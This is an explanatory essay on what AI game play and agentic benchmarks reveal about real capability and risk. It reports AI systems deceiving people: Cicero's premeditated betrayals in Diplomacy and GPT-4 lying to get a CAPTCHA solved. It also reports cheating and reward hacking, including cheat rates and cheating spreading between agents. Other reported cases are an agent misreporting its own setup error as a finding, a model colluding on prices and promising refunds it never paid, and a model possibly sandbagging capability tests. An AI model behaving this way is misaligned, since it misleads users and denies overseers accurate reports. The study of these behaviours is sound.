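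Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a language model joined to a planning program. The language model had learned from nearly 13 million messages that people had sent in online games. The planner first predicted what each player would do, on the assumption that players want to do well but also tend to behave like typical human players. It looked for the strategy with the highest value of

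expected result − λ × distance from typical human play

The larger λ is, the closer the prediction stays to what people usually do, rather than to the best possible play. The estimate of typical play took the conversation into account, so if England promised to retreat, Cicero assigned a retreat a higher probability.

Cicero then gave each of its own possible actions a score of

u + 0.003 × ln(τ)

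Here u is the result Cicero expected from the action, and τ is the probability that a person who had held the same conversations would choose it. Suppose Cicero has promised to leave an ally alone, and a person in its place would keep that promise 50% of the time and attack 1% of the time. The second term adds 0.003 × ln(50), or about 0.012, more to the score for keeping the promise than to the score for attacking. If u is a share of the points, from 0 to 1, Cicero would attack if it expected to gain more than about 1.2% of the points.

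Cicero's language model received the actions that Cicero planned to take and those it sought from the other player, and wrote a message to match. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave away too much to an enemy. This design was meant to keep Cicero honest about its current intentions. But Cicero reconsidered those intentions whenever it sent or received a message, so it could abandon a sincere promise a few minutes after making it.

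Cicero scored an average of 25.8% in 40 online games in 2022, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The other players did not know they were facing a program.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful", though they acknowledged that some messages contradicted its plans. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the game records and disagreed. They gave several examples:

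- **A trap for England.** Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone did so. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
- **A broken pact.** Playing Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first.
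- **An invented girlfriend.** After a ten-minute breakdown, Cicero explained its absence by saying that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The first example is the most serious because Cicero arranged the attack before making the promise, which Park and colleagues call premeditated deception. However, the planner accounted for the effect of messages only on the current turn, not on a relationship over a whole game. It could therefore coordinate a trick within a turn, but it wasn't designed for long-term scheming. Cicero's mention of a girlfriend probably came from its language model imitating human chat.

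These examples prove that Cicero sometimes deceived people, but not how often. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured this in 24 new games, of which Cicero won 20. The human players knew that some of their opponents were programs. The researchers used software to compare the moves players promised with the moves they made.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a detected broken promise | Messages the recipient thought were lies |
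|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| Person to a person | 1.5% | 7.1% |

People suspected Cicero of lying about twice as often as they suspected one another, yet the software flagged it for breaking promises half as often as it flagged people. Only about half the cases the software flagged were real. It also missed promises about alliances that did not mention a specific move, so it could have overlooked deceptions like the trap for England. The results support a modest version of Meta's claim, that Cicero broke specific promises less often than people did, but not a Meta researcher's stronger statement, quoted by Park and colleagues, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab".

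Deception also explains little of Cicero's success, which came mainly from moving its armies well. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, giving some of them full conversation, some only messages about moves and some random messages. The best arrangement gained only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than random messages, a difference that could easily have been chance. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. In the games with people, Cicero's attempts to persuade a person succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people.

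### Language models in games of war

General language models can play Diplomacy without special training. Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models in eight games each, using another language model to judge whether the four models kept them. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. These figures cannot be compared with Cicero's because they are shares of promises, not of all messages.

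Many of the broken promises were probably mistakes. The models broke 60–78% of their promises to support another player's army or join an attack, a higher rate than for any other kind of promise. Support orders are complicated, and models often got them wrong. The game rejected 6–14% of all the models' orders in the main benchmark. A player who promises help and then writes an invalid order breaks the promise without necessarily lying.

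The same models also became much more aggressive when told to. With basic instructions, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time. This fell to 24.1% after Duffy and colleagues told it that staying put meant certain defeat and that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Most of the aggression therefore came from the instructions. It was also good strategy, since a similar change to the instructions raised another small model's wins from three games in ten to nine in ten.

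The MACHIAVELLI benchmark tests a wider range of harmful choices. Pan and colleagues (2023) built it from 134 text adventure games, in which players choose what a character does next, and labelled the scenes for behaviour such as lying, harming others and seeking power. Park and colleagues cite it as evidence that models such as GPT-4 tend to lie and behave unethically to succeed. Pan and colleagues were more hopeful. They found a tension between scoring well and behaving ethically, but they could make competent agents less harmful by instructing them differently.

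Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts in some simulations, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. This is more worrying than aggression in Diplomacy because a government might want a model's advice on military and diplomatic decisions, and because conquest was not the stated aim. But the countries and casualties were fictional, and a model may respond to such a scenario as if it were a story that should have a dramatic event.

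*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), a blog post by a developer who builds AI for governments, describes a language model playing the strategy game Civilization VI. The model had a strong trade network and was close to a diplomatic victory, but for about a hundred turns it failed to notice French culture spreading through every city. After its other responses failed, it built two nuclear devices and destroyed Toulouse, but France still won.

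The model's failure to notice France is more informative than the bomb that gave the post its title, since a human player in a losing position might also have used one. A person playing Civilization sees the map, the movements and the warnings all at once. The model had 76 tools that returned information only when it used them, so it had no information about threats it did not check. In another game it missed the spread of a rival religion for 76 turns, despite standing instructions to monitor religion. An office assistant that sees only the files it opens could miss a slow change in the same way.

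### Does lying in a game predict lying elsewhere?

People who bluff at poker are not usually more likely to cheat their customers. The players have all agreed to a game that allows bluffing, and they follow other rules outside it. A language model might make the same distinction. If so, its broken promises in Diplomacy would show that it can deceive when deception is part of the game, but not that it tends to deceive people who rely on it.

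Cicero cannot make that distinction because it only plays Diplomacy. But Meta also tried to make it honest by tying each message to a plan, which failed in some cases because the plan could change. Developers who want an assistant to keep its promises could have the same problem if they check only whether its statements match its intentions at the time.

General models have also deceived people outside games. Park and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and told the person that it had a vision impairment. As in Diplomacy, a false statement helped the model with its assigned task. But one episode in a test does not show how often a model would lie in ordinary use.

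A better experiment would test the same models in Diplomacy, where they could win by lying, and in a simulated sales job. In the sales job, they would have clear instructions to be honest but could earn more commission by misleading customers. If the models that broke the most promises in Diplomacy also misled the most customers, game behaviour would be a useful warning. If the two rankings were unrelated, Diplomacy would mostly measure how well a model understands what each situation allows. The models should have similar ability, since weak models may break promises through incompetence.

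### From a burning boat to cheating agents

OpenAI published the best-known example of a cheating game program in December 2016. Its researchers had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Clark and Amodei report in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* that its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the program scored about 20% more than human players on average.

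The researchers rewarded the boat-racing program for its score because they assumed that a high score would mean good racing. The program learned whatever raised the score, whether or not it helped finish the race. This is reward hacking, and it is a risk whenever developers train a system on an imperfect measure of success, such as the number of targets hit or software tests passed.

General models now do many tasks that a computer marks, and some of the models cheat. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios.

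| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Rates can differ greatly even between models from one company, as they do for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash. More capable models do not necessarily cheat more, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the strongest models available and had the lowest rates in the table. CoastRunners showed that a learning system could exploit a bad measure, but nobody could have used it to predict these rates.

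Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (November 2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, and published the plans in advance. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

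This goes beyond the CoastRunners example, in which the boat program found its trick through trial and error in training. Vaid's agents had already finished training and were responding to what another agent did. A company that tests each agent alone could measure a very low rate of cheating, then see it spread once the agents work as a team. Vaid also found that the cheating carried over to new tasks, which makes it harder to dismiss as a quirk of one test.

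### Foresight or hindsight?

Once we know how later AI systems failed, we can easily find warnings in old games. Game programs have done hundreds of strange things. If 20 of these became well known, and each had a 15% chance of resembling some later AI failure by luck, we would expect three matches even if games had no predictive value. People rarely write about the strange behaviour that resembled no later failure. For example, AlphaStar once trapped its own units behind its factories, which has no obvious counterpart in language models.

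Predictions made in advance are better evidence, and there was one for reward hacking. In June 2016, six months before OpenAI published the CoastRunners example, Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a problem to expect in AI systems generally. Their explanation came from thinking about how reward works and did not depend on games. The CoastRunners boat memorably confirmed the prediction, and later language models also fitted the explanation.

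Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable. They made this argument before most of the relevant evidence was available. The later failures of Go defences and the jailbreaks of language models are consistent with it. However, image classifiers had already shown the same weakness, which made the prediction less bold.

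The case that games foreshadowed deceptive AI is weaker. Even before Cicero, people could expect that a system trained to win a game of alliances might mislead its allies, and it is still unclear whether such behaviour predicts anything outside games. Yudkowsky's warnings about AlphaGo came before general models existed, but nothing so far closely matches the clearest of them, about a machine that looks harmless until it has won.

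Park and colleagues describe four kinds of deception in general models. Strategic lying has clear parallels in Diplomacy. The other three are flattering users by agreeing with them, repeating common misconceptions from human writing, and giving false explanations of how the model reached an answer. AlphaGo and AlphaStar did not foreshadow these because they had no users to please and never had to explain their decisions. Games were most informative about failures that come from pursuing a score or facing an opponent, and provided little evidence about failures that come from learning to talk to people.

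If the Civilization example's author is right about why the model missed France, agents that manage a company's accounts or supplies through separate tools should also miss slow changes they have no reason to check, even when one of their tools would reveal them. Developers could test this by planting a gradual problem, such as a supplier that raises its prices by 1% a week, and comparing an agent that must ask for each figure with one that sees all the figures on one screen.

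## How well do agentic benchmark scores predict real work and real risk?

Agentic benchmarks, in which a model takes many actions to complete each task, have largely replaced chess and Go as measures of AI progress. Like games, they usually have a clear goal, automatic scoring and a fresh start after each failure. For example, a model might have to speed up a program in a private copy of the files, where a script times the result. But a company that does the same work on its live website can lose customers if a change goes wrong.

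A high score on these benchmarks is also more informative than a high score in a game. One benchmark can contain hundreds of different tasks, such as repairing software, training a small neural network and breaking into a test computer. The models are general too, so one that repairs a program can also write to the customers the fault affected.

Agentic benchmark scores have tracked the improvement of models over time fairly well, but they have repeatedly overstated how much work a model can finish without a person correcting it. It remains unclear how much useful work a given score implies. The scores are good evidence about some dangerous abilities but weak evidence about whether a model would misuse them.

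### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time skilled people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

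success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time people need, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 8 hours and b is 0.6.

| Time people need | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 70% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 30% |
| 160 hours | 14% |

The 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon. An employer who needed the work to be right 80% of the time could give this model tasks of up to 48 minutes, but not a full day's work.

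The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying would not have helped with many of its failures.

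### The newest horizons and their precision

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This time horizon, the length of task that models can complete, has been doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with the 196 days (about 6.4 months) that METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025.

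This was faster than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

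That estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks at the time, and it often had to guess how long those would take people. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which is one reason it added longer tasks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92 hours.

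Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also do not represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily after that. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 200-point Elo gap, by contrast, implies the same expected score anywhere on the scale.

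METR gives two reasons not to treat an eight-hour horizon as a day of professional work. The people it times, like new employees or freelance contractors, know little about the project beforehand, so someone familiar with the code might finish much sooner. The tasks are also "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that a computer cannot score.

### Does a model that passes tests save people time?

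In a 2025 trial, METR directly tested whether AI helps experienced programmers. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

Benchmarks at the time did little to predict this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers used, had a time horizon of about an hour, so it could plausibly have helped with many parts of their work. But the model lacked the developers' knowledge of their projects, and they had to check and correct what it wrote.

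The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it does not show how much today's models help. METR later tried to repeat it with newer tools. Developers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the uncertainty range included no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

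In a November 2026 pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to use an older or a newer AI model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that they had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This supports the view that newer, higher-scoring models help people more. However, a computer could measure success exactly, as in most benchmarks, so the pilot is weaker evidence about work without a clear score.

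Automatic tests can also accept work that people would reject. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the tests on 38% of them, but METR judged none of it ready to use, because of problems such as missing documentation and inadequate tests. In a larger 2026 check, maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. They would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes.

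A rejected change can still be useful if a person can fix it quickly, so a 50% rejection rate doesn't halve the value of the work. But it does mean that the score alone cannot show how much work the agent saves people.

### Freelance projects and vending machines

The Remote Labor Index, launched in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on 240 freelance projects that people had already completed for pay. The projects include animation, architecture, video editing and data analysis. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

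Those results are far below what GPT-5's time horizon would suggest. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours. With a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and the slope of 0.6 used above, the formula gives GPT-5 a 27% chance of completing a task of that length. This estimate was too high because METR's tasks mostly involve software, whereas many of the freelance projects required design skill and tools that models used badly. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2.5% is a poor guide to what they can do now, but it is still good evidence that a time horizon measured on one kind of work may not apply to another.

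Vending-Bench and the shop trials that followed it allow a closer comparison because the same model ran both a simulated business and a real one. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished with an average of about $1,570, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, although some of the model's runs went badly.

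Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's office, and it lost money. It sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When someone offered $100 for a pack of drinks worth $15, it did not take the sale. The real customers negotiated, joked and tested what they could get away with, while the simulated ones had responded only to things like price and weather.

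Newer models and better tools later made the office shop mostly profitable. But when *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom in late 2025, reporters persuaded the AI model running it to give away its stock. Vending-Bench had measured whether a model could keep a business running over a long period, but not whether it could resist customers asking for free goods, which turned out to be just as important.

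### Work inside AI companies and research groups

Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, which gave it a clear standard for judging the results. Mantell and Stewart report that six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

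The mistakes were often errors of judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little space to write, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a fault in its own setup. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's charts but produced a cluttered graph, while a human designer made a simple one.

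A model that meets 65% of individual requirements can have a much lower success rate on whole pieces of work. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements, and the model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one. It would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. With a 90% chance per requirement, it would meet all ten 35% of the time, and with a 99% chance, 90% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how models could go from needing constant correction to needing little within a few releases.

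Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI removed that task from its test and now partly automates it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The index can be used to identify the strongest models, but a model that ranks first may still not be good enough to work unsupervised.

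OpenAI published similar evidence about its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). In September, Fortune (2026) reported that people had stepped in at least once in over half the cases where agents worked for four to eight hours and succeeded.

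In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam concludes that benchmark forecasts are far too high. He converts scores on Epoch AI's index into METR's measure and estimates an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. He calculates that this is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work, which would be about 12 minutes.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation rather than a METR measurement. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours and the slope is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about four hours, or 20 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also raises the possibility that some of the internal tasks were impossible. If 15% were, a model would have to complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks, and the same curve would give an 80% horizon of only 24 minutes.

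OpenAI's 46% is a better basis for comparison because it does not depend on such a high success rate. A 40-hour horizon implies a success rate of about 83% on a three-hour task, or 70% if 15% of tasks are impossible. Both are well above 46%. If OpenAI's hours measure how long the agents ran, people would probably have needed longer for the same work, so the true gap would be smaller. Even so, the benchmark seems to overstate what agents can do alone in research, but by much less than a factor of 133.

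Results on METR's new tasks suggest a reason for the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scores have risen fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which are also the tasks where developers can most easily use reinforcement learning.

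### What risk assessments take from benchmarks

Poor judgement makes a model less useful, and it may also limit the harm the model could do. METR relied heavily on limits of this kind when it assessed Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with harmful goals or tendencies. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

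Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

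The review relied on Anthropic's internal report rather than new tests. Benchmarks matter most to the part about capability. In an earlier review of Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed its own time-horizon measurements among its evidence and noted that they also informed its view of how often Anthropic's models cheated. Judging the safeguards and training requires other evidence, such as monitoring records and deliberate attempts to train a misaligned model.

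An argument that risk is low because models have limited capability weakens as models improve. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they grew about two and a half times between mid-July, the date the report covers, and early December. The risk may not have grown by the same factor, since METR's tasks do not directly measure a model's ability to deceive its developers. But a reassuring conclusion from July needs checking again by December, even if the models' goals haven't changed.

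The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, drew a much more alarming conclusion from partly similar evidence. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Before this update, even the author with the shortest forecast had given only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029.

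The group has long used time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's measure the best available benchmark for predicting very capable AI. However, the main evidence for the November change was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. METR had published such an estimate for Anthropic five days earlier. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the increase.

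This estimate also depends partly on benchmarks, because METR used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure the speed of progress. Treating rising scores as evidence of more capable models, and their faster rise as separate evidence that AI is accelerating research, risks counting some of the same data twice. METR had other evidence from inside Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of it had several plausible interpretations.

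Experts also disagree about what the estimate means for Anthropic's safety rules. The company set a warning threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI was a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon reach this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

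The forecast for 2027 could be right even though models still lack judgement. METR's finding that none of the AI-designed tests was useful is evidence against the forecast, since leading researchers must choose good questions as well as answer them. But in July, models' scores on the board game Earthborne Rangers also didn't improve with practice, and by the end of the year some models were learning well. Models' current lack of judgement is therefore better evidence about 2026 than about the end of 2027.

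### What a 40-hour time horizon supports

Suppose a newspaper reports that GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of 40 hours, and readers draw the same five conclusions people have drawn from game victories.

The score provides little support for the *requirement claim*, that tasks this long need general intelligence. Astra is a general model, but a specialised coding system might do just as well on METR's tasks. People also have less reason to rely on this claim than they did with Deep Blue, because they can test Astra's breadth directly by giving it other work.

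The *system-transfer claim* is that the model itself will be useful elsewhere. On this claim, the score is a good reason to try Astra on similar software projects, but a poor reason to let it run a shop or design graphics unsupervised. Five more facts would make the score much more useful to a company.

| What the company should find out | How it could change the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Training on similar tasks | If developers trained the model on tasks like these, it may do worse on unfamiliar work |
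| Harness | With different software around it, Astra scored 99.9% or 62.7% on the same set of small games |
| Cost | Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 of coding agents' work a day |
| Reliability | With a slope of 0.6, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success is about four hours at 80% |
| Cheating | If the model succeeds at half of the 40-hour tasks but cheats on a tenth of them, its honest success rate is 40% and its true horizon about 20 hours |

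METR addresses part of this by choosing a suitable harness for each model and having reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking. Other benchmarks may be run less carefully. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight of them in October, verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

The *method-transfer claim* looks strong for work that a computer can check. The training methods that raised scores in coding also raised them in mathematics. The claim is weaker for choosing research directions or managing staff, where people may disagree about what counts as success and may not know for years whether they achieved it.

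The score's support for the *nearness claim*, that general AI is closer than people thought, depends on what people expected. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 25% chance of arriving within 20 years. She thinks a 40-hour horizon by now was 90% likely if general AI is that near and 50% likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, so her estimate should rise to about 38%.

Agentic benchmark scores support the *risk claim* for one specific ability. A model that can complete week-long software and cybersecurity tasks could also carry out parts of a long cyberattack. The scores do not show whether the model would do so on its own initiative, or whether anyone would give it the access it needed. Simulated businesses can provide some evidence about initiative. In Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised refunds that it did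 not pay and agreed with competitors to keep prices high. But it may have recognised the simulation, in which case this behaviour is weak evidence for the same reason that lying in Diplomacy is.

### What a low score fails to rule out

A model with a time horizon of only one hour could still be dangerous. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, which is sensible for measuring difficulty. But a criminal could use the model to run 1,000 one-hour frauds at once and do a great deal of damage.

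Criminals can also tolerate more failure than employers can, because an attack that works 1% of the time may still be worth repeating. If attempts were independent, 500 of them would have a 99% chance of at least one success. But real attempts aren't fully independent. GPT-5, for example, failed every time at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Repetition helps only if the model can sometimes succeed, and a test with six attempts per task will often miss a 1% success rate.

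A low score may also understate what a model can do. The harness might hide information the model needs, as happened with the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, or the developers might not have tried hard enough to get its best performance. More worryingly, Anthropic acknowledges among the limitations of its risk report that its models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. A model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately fail it and get the same score as a model that could not do the task.
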